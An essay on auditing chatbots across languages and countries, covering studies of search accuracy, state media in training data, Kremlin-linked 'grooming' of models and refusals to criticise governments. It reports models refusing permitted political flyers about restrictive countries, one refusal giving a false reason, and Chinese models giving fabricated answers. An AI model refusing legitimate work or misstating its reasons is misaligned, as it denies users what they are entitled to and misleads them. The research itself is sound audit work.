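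Searching doesn't help if the model finds the wrong page. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, using news too recent for the models to have learned in training. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six regional services of BBC News: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions in the same language. One Hindi question asked when and where on a road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed.

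Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI then answered the day's questions at the same time, with web search on. In total, they gave 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions. Accuracy was between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent for five of the services but 79.3 per cent for Hindi, and every model did worst in Hindi. GPT-4o mini, the oldest and smallest model, widened the gap. The daily error counts imply that it got only about 54 per cent of the Hindi questions right. Without it, average accuracy was about 84 per cent in Hindi and 92 to 95 per cent elsewhere.

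These scores are higher than ordinary users should expect. On a later day, the researchers asked the same questions with and without answer options, and accuracy fell from 87 per cent with options to about 71 per cent without them. The researchers also sent their questions through APIs, although the paper describes its subject as the web interfaces that hundreds of millions of people use.

Suzgun and colleagues attribute the Hindi gap mainly to search. In one case, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but the models found English pages that gave 10 to 12 per cent and answered from those. Three automated judges attributed 39 per cent of all 1,497 errors to a failure to find relevant material and 33 per cent to a source that covered the right subject but gave different details.

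The researchers also point out that models answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. But English Wikipedia supplied only 3.1 per cent of those citations, and it was also among the three most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, which the models answered nearly as well as English ones. Using a source with different details accounted for about the same share of errors in French (39.5 per cent) as in Hindi (38.5 per cent). A preference for English pages may cause errors in Hindi, but it doesn't by itself explain why the models did so much worse in Hindi than in Russian.

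A test without web search supports the researchers' explanation better. With search off, the models got 51 to 61 per cent of the American questions right and about 60 per cent of the Hindi ones. Turning search on added 31 to 46 percentage points for the American questions but as little as 15 for the Hindi ones. If the models did worse in Hindi because they understood it badly, we would expect them to do worse without search too.

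However, the study asked different questions in each language. The Hindi questions came from Hindi articles and the English questions from American ones, so prompt language and subject changed together. BBC Hindi published more about local events, transport and education, topics the models did worse on in every language. Comparing only questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Even within a topic, a school in an Indian village may have less coverage online than a school district in Texas, whatever language the user writes in.

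All the requests came from servers in the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have produced more English results for Hindi questions than a user in India would get. Asking each question in both Hindi and English, from both countries, would separate the effect of language from that of location.

### The same question with and without web search

The organisation Policy Genome asks chatbots translated questions repeatedly, some with web search on and others with it off. Its *Narrative Monitor* reports 23 audits run between 22 and 26 September 2026, including one about the annulment of Romania's presidential election. With search off, Qwen3.7 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, confirmed in Russian that the court had annulled the vote. In two of three rounds it denied this in English and Romanian, and one English answer said that "the election itself remains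 fully intact".

Three rounds are too few to be sure that language made the difference. If the third round contained no denials, there were four denials in nine answers. If those four were distributed at random, the chance that none of them would be among the three Russian answers is about one in eight. Policy Genome also asked Qwen a differently worded question about the same election, and Qwen confirmed the annulment in English all three times.

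Translating a question also changes its wording, so any audit that compares languages has to separate the two effects. An auditor could write several versions of the question in English and several in Romanian, then check whether answers differ more between the languages than between versions in the same language.

The clearest difference came from Grok 4.6. When asked whether Marine Le Pen's party, the National Rally, is pro-Russian, it opened with "yes" in all five Ukrainian answers and "no" in all five French ones. If language made no difference, five "yes" and five "no" answers would split exactly by language less than 1 per cent of the time. Search was off in three of the five rounds, so the pages Grok retrieved can't be the whole explanation.

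Both sets of answers acknowledged the party's ties to Russia. The French answers used "pro-Russian" in a narrower sense, such as acting for the Kremlin, while the Ukrainian answers relied on the party's history and positions. Their first words gave opposite verdicts, but both answers could be factually correct.

Answers can also differ between languages when the question leaves out a detail. Policy Genome asked about Russian interference in French presidential elections without naming a year. With search on, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned attacks on likely candidates for 2027 in English, Russian and German, but left them out of all three French answers. Policy Genome says the missing year may explain part of the difference and that a follow-up should name the 2027 campaign.

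With search off, all seven models gave answers with the same meaning in every tested language to two questions: whether the American president can cancel or postpone the 2026 congressional elections, and whether non-citizens vote in large enough numbers to change federal results. Small differences could still exist, since an error that occurs 20 per cent of the time in one language has about an even chance of not appearing in three rounds.

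Policy Genome also compared the search results behind 98 Russian answers with those behind the matching English answers from the same model in the same round. Russian state or state-linked media, such as RIA and RT, appeared in the saved results for 14 of the Russian answers and none of the English ones.

A split of 14 to 0 would almost never happen by chance if the 98 pairs were independent, but the 14 cases come from only five questions. Five questions with differences all in the same direction would give a p-value of 0.06. The direction is still plausible because Toepfl and colleagues found a similar language gap on Google. The results don't show that the models read or relied on those pages. Policy Genome highlights one case in which the answer did follow the source, when Mistral's model used an article about Armenia from fondsk.ru, a site under EU sanctions.

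It is less clear whose search engine found these sources. Policy Genome reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models. Azzetta had used the same service for an earlier version of the Iran audit, and later discovered that its default setting used the companies' own search for only five providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For the others, it used Exa, an American search index, without notifying users. Azzetta withdrew two published reports because some of their findings about DeepSeek and Mistral were really about Exa.

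In Policy Genome's list, Mistral accounts for seven of the 14 cases, Qwen and Claude for three each, and DeepSeek for one. If Policy Genome kept the default setting, 11 of the 14 could reflect Exa's index rather than the search these companies' own apps use. Policy Genome warns that OpenRouter may supply the search itself and that the saved links don't always show which engine handled a request.

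Azzetta's new audit scored answers to politically sensitive questions about Iran from 1 (agreeing with the state's account) to 3 (challenging it), with 0 for declining to answer. When seven models all used the search engine Exa, their average scores were within 0.08 of each other. When five of them used their own companies' search, the averages spanned about 0.2. Auditors should use the same search engine for every model if they want to compare models, but each product's own search if they want to know what users see.

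### State media in the training data

When an answer changes with the language even though search is off, the cause may be the model's training. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments influence chatbots by controlling the news that models learn from. They tested the steps of this argument in six studies, five of them about China.

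The researchers began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected: about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, and found matches in 3.1 million documents. That is only 1.64 per cent of the total, but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

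Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who removed those sites from the training data would leave most of the text in.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that the companies' models had memorised the state texts. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of those texts and asked them to continue. The models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as many as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. The models were unlikely to guess ten exact words by luck, so they had probably seen many of these phrases in training.

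None of this shows that the texts changed any answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model that Meta had trained on relatively little Chinese text, and trained copies of it further on different documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- a random sample of other Chinese web text from CulturaX

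Each copy then went through the same standard English-language training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers asked the copies 144 questions about China and compared their answers with those of the original model.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80 per cent of comparisons when asked in Chinese. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, to a lesser extent, so training on any Chinese text could have some effect. The scripted articles had a larger effect than the matched ones, which shows that the scripted text had an effect of its own. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on random web text said yes, but the copy trained on scripted news said China is a democracy.

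This experiment is the main reason to read the results causally, since the researchers controlled which documents each copy of the model saw. Answers changed most in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, then Korean. English answers also changed, but less. The effect may depend on language because traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean share some tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, with simplified Chinese.

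The experiment can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before, and the new articles came late in its training, so they may have had more influence than they would have had among billions of other documents. Waight and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how closely their procedure resembles what companies do, although they got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

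They therefore checked whether commercial models behaved as they expected from the experiment. They asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in Chinese and English and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which prompt had produced which answer, judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For 191 questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer from the Chinese prompt about half the time, so the Chinese answers weren't more favourable on every subject.

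With this measure, random variation is as likely to favour one language as the other. If language had no effect, the expected result would therefore be 50 per cent, so the auditor doesn't need duplicate runs to estimate how much answers vary by chance. But the measure shows only how consistently the answers differ, not by how much. If every Chinese answer were only slightly more favourable, careful raters might still choose it nearly every time.

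The pattern was stronger in larger models. With an automated judge, the figure was 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for GPT-4o, and 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. These models are old, but the researchers replicated the main audits with the newest models available when the paper came out.

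The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of a language. The researchers asked about each country's politics in English and in its own language, using 4,941 prompts in all. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the local answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

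This result is only a correlation. The countries with little press freedom include Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, whose languages have little text online. Models may write worse answers in such languages, and automated judges may misread those answers. The Chinese studies make state media a more convincing explanation because they test the steps between state media and the models' answers, but they don't show how much of the pattern in the other 37 countries is due to state media.

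### Why do chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites?

Waight and colleagues think governments have so far influenced models mostly by accident, but others believe Russia is already doing it on purpose. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, written for NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) studied Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They argued that it floods the web to reach chatbots rather than human readers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

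NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. According to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48 per cent and gave no real answer in 18 per cent. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different explanation, data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly poor ones. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok through their web interfaces, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of these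 came from Copilot, and most didn't endorse the claim.

All 13 prompts were about claims that the network had spread, but some of these claims had more reliable coverage than others. Three prompts were about broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. All 34 citations of Pravda were in answers to the other ten prompts, which were about obscure details. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because they find nothing better, and that successful flooding would have affected answers about the broad claims too.

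The 34 and 5 per cent figures aren't directly comparable. Alyukov and colleagues used only five of NewsGuard's prompts, and they criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure claims and for counting some answers even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. Timing may also matter. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, because models start to cite debunks once they appear. By late April, NewsGuard's March report had been widely covered, and that coverage could have filled some of the voids.

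Chatbots also cite sources tied to the Russian state other than Pravda. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Eighteen per cent of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Language made little difference, with 12 of 60 answers citing such sources in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in German and French. But the study didn't include Russian, and it changed the VPN location along with the language.

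The two explanations are also compatible. An article in Lawfare describes how disinformation can exploit data voids once a story has spread across enough fringe sites. A large number of Pravda pages could strongly affect answers on obscure subjects, where few reliable pages compete with them, and have almost no effect on well-covered ones. Alyukov and colleagues consider deliberate targeting unlikely because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin stories of every kind instead of concentrating on obscure ones. But such broad copying will still fill some voids unintentionally.

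To separate the explanations, an auditor would have to vary the amount of reliable coverage and the amount of flooding independently. They predict different rates at which chatbots repeat a false claim:

| Reliable pages | Pravda pages | If only the void matters | If only flooding matters | If flooding works only in a void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | High | Low | Low |
| Few | Many | High | High | High |
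| Many | Few | Low | Low | Low |
| Many | Many | Low | High | Low |

Alyukov and colleagues tested claims that Pravda had spread, which correspond to the second and fourth rows. Their results count against the idea that flooding works regardless of coverage, but they don't distinguish a void from a flooded void, because both predict the same results in those rows. Testing the first row would help distinguish them, using obscure false claims that appear on a few minor websites but that Pravda hasn't copied. If chatbots repeat these claims just as often as those Pravda spread, the lack of good sources is enough to explain the problem.

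Researchers could also follow claims over time, asking chatbots about them every day and recording when Pravda pages and fact-checks appear. Or they could build their own search tool, give a model the same results with and without the Pravda pages, and compare its answers. If the model still repeats the claim without those pages by citing another poor source, flooding made little difference to that answer.

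These tests concern web search, but flooding might also work through training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are still a tiny part of the archive, which adds about two billion pages a month, and developers filter the archive before training on it.

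DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned from Pravda, because the training data of the open model it used, Llama 3.1, ended in December 2023. DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the start of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced an RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. A text's presence in the archive is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned it.

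The experiment by Waight and colleagues offers a way to test the effect of training. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on Pravda articles and another on the same number of articles about the same events from other sources, then ask both about the false claims with search off. Comparing obscure claims with well-covered ones would show whether flooding also works better in training when there is little other coverage. The remedy depends on whether the false claims come from search or training. A company can block a website from its search results in a day, but it may have to retrain a model to remove what the model has already learned.

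## Whose rules does a chatbot apply?

A chatbot can be right to give different answers in two countries. A Romanian who lives and works in Warsaw, for example, has to follow Romanian rules to vote for Romania's president, but Polish law sets how much notice her employer must give her. If her brother in Bucharest asks how much notice his employer must give him, he should get an answer based on Romanian law.

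### Three kinds of question

Before collecting any answers, an auditor has to decide what ought to happen when the user's location or language changes. That depends on the question:

| Kind of question | Example | What should happen | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer everywhere | "When did Romania's Constitutional Court annul the presidential election?" | The facts stay the same | More errors or omissions for some users |
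| Right answer depends on jurisdiction | "How much notice must my employer give me?" | The answer follows the law that applies to the user | Another country's law, presented as the user's own |
| Contested | "Was the court right to annul the election?" | Users get a comparable account of the disagreement | One side's case is missing for some users |

If a question has one right answer, the auditor can use a single answer key and compare accuracy directly. Many legal questions have one right answer once they name a place. De la Fuente and colleagues asked about voting in particular American states, so the correct answers were the same in English and Spanish, and the lower accuracy in Spanish was a fault.

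If the right answer depends on jurisdiction, the auditor needs a separate answer key for each country. Measuring how much the answers overlap would be misleading, because a chatbot that gave everyone American tax rules would look perfectly consistent. A chatbot answers well if it applies the right country's law, asks which country the user means, or states which country's rules it is describing. The user's location is usually a better clue to the right country than their language, but it isn't always enough, because a Romanian in Warsaw may be asking about Romanian rules.

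Contested questions have no agreed answer that an auditor can check a chatbot against. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes how Waight and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it answered that China isn't generally considered one. In Chinese, it answered that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'" Neither answer is plainly false. An auditor can check whether both answers mention the same arguments and evidence, but needs a standard of fairness to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

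### Which country's law?

Some chatbots have given people advice based on the wrong country's law. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. Wang and Suresh wanted to know whether models infer the country from the language of the question.

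Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services that named no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Chinese. They sent the prompts to four American and three Chinese models under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 60 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 2,520 answers. One bilingual coder read them all without knowing which model had written each one, and recorded whose rules each answer described.

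Combining the published figures for the American and Chinese models gives these percentages:

| Instruction | Prompt language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's | Several countries' | No particular country's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
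| Only one answer | English | 74.5 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Only one answer | Chinese | 2 | 53.3 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The abstract highlights the last two rows, in which the models were told to give one answer. They assumed American rules for 74.5 per cent of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3 per cent of the Chinese ones. Without that instruction, the English default was the weaker of the two, because the models assumed American rules for only 24 per cent of the English prompts and more often compared several countries. The share of Chinese prompts that got Chinese rules was nearly the same with or without the instruction.

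All seven models, whichever country they came from, applied Chinese rules more often when the prompt was in Chinese, and they did so under every condition. The size of the effect is less certain because seven models are a small sample. For the American models given no instructions, the difference was 42.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 17 to 65 points.

Wang and Suresh describe this as an association between language and assumed country, not an effect of language alone. They mention that the companies' services might add hidden instructions about the user's region. That can't explain the whole pattern, because three of the models ran on the researchers' own computers. For one of these, Llama 3.1-8B, 49 per cent of English answers were based on American rules, compared with 2 per cent of Chinese answers.

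The wording of the prompts is harder to rule out. Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, but some clues remain. The English prompts use American spelling and refer to "labor unions", which a British writer would normally call trade unions. The Chinese prompts use the simplified characters of mainland China rather than the traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong. They also use mainland law's term for corporate income tax, literally "enterprise income tax". Rerunning the prompts with British spelling and with traditional characters would show how much these clues matter. Such clues wouldn't be a flaw in a study of ordinary users, whose own spelling and vocabulary also suggest where they are from.

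The labels seem fairly reliable. A second coder relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83 per cent (a kappa of 0.78). But the researchers don't report repeated runs, so the study doesn't directly measure noise. The short noun phrases also leave out details that real questions often contain, such as a currency or the name of a benefit.

The study didn't vary the user's location, so it can't show what happens when location and language suggest different countries. A Chinese speaker in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance probably needs Canadian rules. A chatbot that has the user's location might give those rules, or it might still give China's because the question is in Chinese. An auditor could test this by stating a location in Canada, China or the United States and asking each question in both languages.

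Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the missing location or state the scope of its answer, though they acknowledge that too many questions would be tiresome. Their category for answers about no particular country doesn't measure how useful those answers are. A chatbot that explains that most countries have some form of unemployment insurance avoids applying the wrong law, but users can't learn from that answer whether they qualify.

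### Criticism of ten governments

National law can also affect what a model will write. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this by keeping the user the same and changing the country the request was about. Meta created the Board to review the company's content decisions on its social networks and still funds it through a trust. One of the ten models tested was Meta's, but the Board says the company had no role in the research. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026), the Board has been trying to extend its influence to AI companies, none of which has publicly shown interest in working with it.

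The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). It compared them with five places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, it wrote requests about four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general.

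The researchers used seven requests about each target. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the government. The last two asked for a justification of violence and a limerick about it. In March 2026 the researchers sent every request five times to each of the ten models, in English and from an Australian IP address. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, which left 13,524 answers.

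| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% | 8.63 (2.75 to 27.10) | below 0.001 |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% | 0.88 (0.43 to 1.80) | 0.73 |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.64) | 0.12 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a refusal, meaning the number of refusals divided by the number of other answers. For flyers and limericks, the raw percentages give a ratio of about 3.2. The higher figure comes from a mixed-effects regression, which allows each model, country and target its own baseline refusal rate. Some models almost never refuse, and averaging them with the others lowers the raw ratio. For violence, the report's two percentages may be swapped, since the regression estimates slightly more refusals for restrictive places, but that difference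 isn't significant.

A simpler test treats each place as one observation. The four places with the most refusals of flyers and limericks were all restrictive, Taiwan was fifth, and the remaining restrictive country was sixth. Randomly assigning the labels "restrictive" and "permissive" to the ten places would produce an ordering at least this favourable to the Board's hypothesis in 2 of 252 cases, or just under 1 per cent. The result therefore doesn't depend on treating thousands of similar answers as independent.

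Labelling errors can't explain it either. The Oversight Board used automated judges to identify refusals, and its reviewers checked the judges against 390 answers they had labelled by hand. The judges caught 97.6 per cent of the refusals and correctly labelled 97.3 per cent of the other answers as non-refusals. Correcting for those error rates would change the figure for flyers from 14 to about 12 per cent and the figure for limericks from 34 to about 33 per cent, provided the judges were equally accurate for both groups of countries.

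The average conceals large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the report gives for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
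| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The report's separate figures for Taiwan contradict some of these rates. In the figures, Gemini 3 Flash refuses a quarter of the requests about Taiwan, but in the text it refuses none. The labels of the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models appear to be swapped, because exchanging the two Gemini labels with the two DeepSeek labels, and the two GPT labels with each other, reproduces the rates in the text and the overall average of 14 per cent.

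The figures for the Claude models don't have this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent of those about the other permissive places. Taiwan's laws can't be the reason, since the Board chose Taiwan as a place that doesn't punish such criticism. The model may have treated Taiwan as a sensitive subject because of its dispute with China. If so, general political sensitivity, rather than particular laws, could also explain some of the refusals about restrictive countries.

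The reasons given for refusing were often misleading. When asked for a flyer against Turkey's president, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied in one run that it couldn't target world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, while refusing all five against each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince.

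The models were equally likely to refuse to give an opinion for both groups of countries, but the opinions they gave differed. The models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments (p = 0.03) and more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones (p = 0.02). These results are weaker than the one for flyers and limericks. The Board ran six such tests, and neither p-value would stay below 0.05 if it were multiplied by six to correct for this. Most of the answers also came from a few models that rarely declined to give an opinion.

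### Why did the models refuse?

The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, but suggests that training data, later training and company decisions about risk may all contribute.

Laws that punish criticism also reduce how much of it appears online, so models may learn from text in which few people mock the king of Thailand. State media may add praise, as Waight and colleagues found for China. This could help explain favourable opinions, but it explains refusals less well. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent of those about restrictive countries, although both are Google models and presumably learned from much of the same web. The Board thinks that training data may explain some of the weaker differences, and that consistent behaviour more likely comes from alignment, the later training that teaches a model how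 to respond.

Companies may also have trained their models to be cautious, to protect users or limit their own liability. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits because handing out a flyer is riskier than reading a poem. Their opinions also showed caution. When models advised against protesting, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned "risk" if the government was restrictive, compared with 12 per cent if it was permissive. But as the flyer refusals show, a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what caused its answer.

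The prompts could have encouraged this caution. The request for a flyer began "There is a protest in" followed by the country's name, so a model might have responded as if the user were in Thailand or China. The Australian IP address probably never reached the models, because the researchers used APIs run by Google and Microsoft. The Board warns that models might refuse to help people in Brisbane protest against China, but it didn't test a request that mentioned Brisbane.

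Stating the user's location would help distinguish the explanations. If a model wrote the flyer against the Thai king for someone in Brisbane but not for someone in Bangkok, it would probably be responding to the danger or the law where the user was. If it refused both, the cause would more likely be a rule or a learned association about the king himself. The published regression combines the flyers with the limericks. Testing the limericks separately would also help, because those requests don't mention a protest.

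A third possibility is that companies deliberately apply restrictive countries' laws. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in one refusal that it couldn't produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting a monarch. However, the model could have learned about those laws from ordinary text and connected them with refusing. The Board also points out that many AI companies, including all six in the study, tell users in their terms not to break local laws. This is weak evidence of a policy on Thailand, because Thai law isn't the local law of a user in Australia.

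Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, makes a similar distinction in *An Export We Don't Want*. He writes that inadequate checks by the companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects. Whatever the cause, the Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer.

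Tang reports that the Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond to the study but got no immediate reply. The legal commentator Clay Calvert largely supported the study. In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), he argues that free-speech advocates should take its findings seriously, but stresses that nobody has established why the models behave this way.

### Chatbots that have to follow national law

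Government documents show that China's restrictions on chatbots are deliberate. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe rules from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The rules prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and they make companies responsible for screening out illegal content and retraining their models. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported that 238 services registered in 2024.

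The regulator also enforces the rules. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". It reported that one company, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

To see how Chinese models behave under these rules, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations for nearly every model. They drew the questions from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. The five American models refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time.

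The Chinese models sometimes gave false answers instead. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models tested.

Pan and Xu consider whether training data or weaker technology could explain the gap. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese and American models differed much less, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions. All the models tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, as we might expect if Chinese text had influenced them. But this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

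That comparison doesn't clearly separate the effect of training data from that of regulation, because Chinese law applies to the training data too. BaiChuan changed its data sources during the 2025 campaign. If a company removed forbidden subjects from both its Chinese and its English text, its model would have little information about them in either language. Filtering the training data would then be one way the company complied with the law.

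The timing is some further evidence that regulation is a cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the rules, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. Pan and Xu make no causal claim about the rules and don't treat the timing as proof, since one early model is very little evidence and ChatGLM also came from an academic group.

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert criticises the proposal as speculative because all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical.

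The way a company applies a legal restriction determines whom it affects. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country where it is illegal. A chatbot company could do the same with a filter that depends on the user's location. If it instead trains the restriction into the model, the restriction can affect users everywhere, including people who use the model through other companies' products. DeepSeek-V3 is a likely example from the Board's own results. All 60 of its opinions about the Chinese authorities were favourable, even though it was running on Google's service, outside any filter that DeepSeek applies to its own app.

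Other restrictions exist only in the consumer product. Pan and Xu collected their main results through APIs but also tried some chatbots by hand. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, certain questions brought up a message suggesting a change of topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

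## How would one run such an audit, and who is allowed to?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refuse more questions in some countries than in others. The auditor picks four countries (Romania, Poland, Ireland and Turkey), three languages (Romanian, Polish and English) and 120 questions, and asks each question five times under every combination:

120 questions × 4 countries × 3 languages × 5 runs × 3 chatbots = 21,600 answers

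Asking each question in every included language from every included country separates the effects of language and location. The audit leaves out Turkish to stay small, so it can show whether being in Turkey changes an answer, but not what most people in Turkey read.

### Decisions before the first question

The list has 40 factual questions with one right answer everywhere, 40 legal questions whose answers depend on jurisdiction, and 40 contested questions. The factual and contested questions name the country they are about, but the legal questions leave it out so that the auditor can see whose law the chatbot applies. Native speakers check the translations, and the auditor writes the checklists and answer keys before seeing any answers.

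The auditor also publishes an analysis plan in advance. Four countries form six pairs, so three languages and three chatbots give 54 comparisons. Even if location had no effect, two or three of these would be expected to appear significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The auditor should therefore name a few main comparisons in the plan, such as refusals in Turkey versus Romania for each chatbot in English, and treat the rest as leads for a later audit.

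The plan also specifies the analysis. For each question, the auditor subtracts one country's refusal rate from the other's, then analyses the 120 differences. This avoids treating each country's 600 answers as 600 independent observations. If a connection fails, the auditor asks again and doesn't count a refusal. If a chatbot is unavailable in Turkey, the auditor leaves it out of every comparison with Turkey.

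### Collecting the answers

In each round, the auditor sends one question in one language to all three chatbots from all four countries at the same moment, which makes 12 queries. At one round every two minutes, the auditor can ask every question in every language once in 12 hours (360 rounds) and five times in five days (1,800 rounds). The auditor shuffles the order every day, starts a new conversation for every query, and uses a different account in each country each day so that one A/B test group can't affect all five runs.

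For every answer, the auditor records:

- the time, the account, the question and its language
- the IP address, the country that a location database gives for it, and any location stated in the settings
- the model version, if the product reveals it, and the other settings
- whether the chatbot searched the web, what it searched for and which pages it cited
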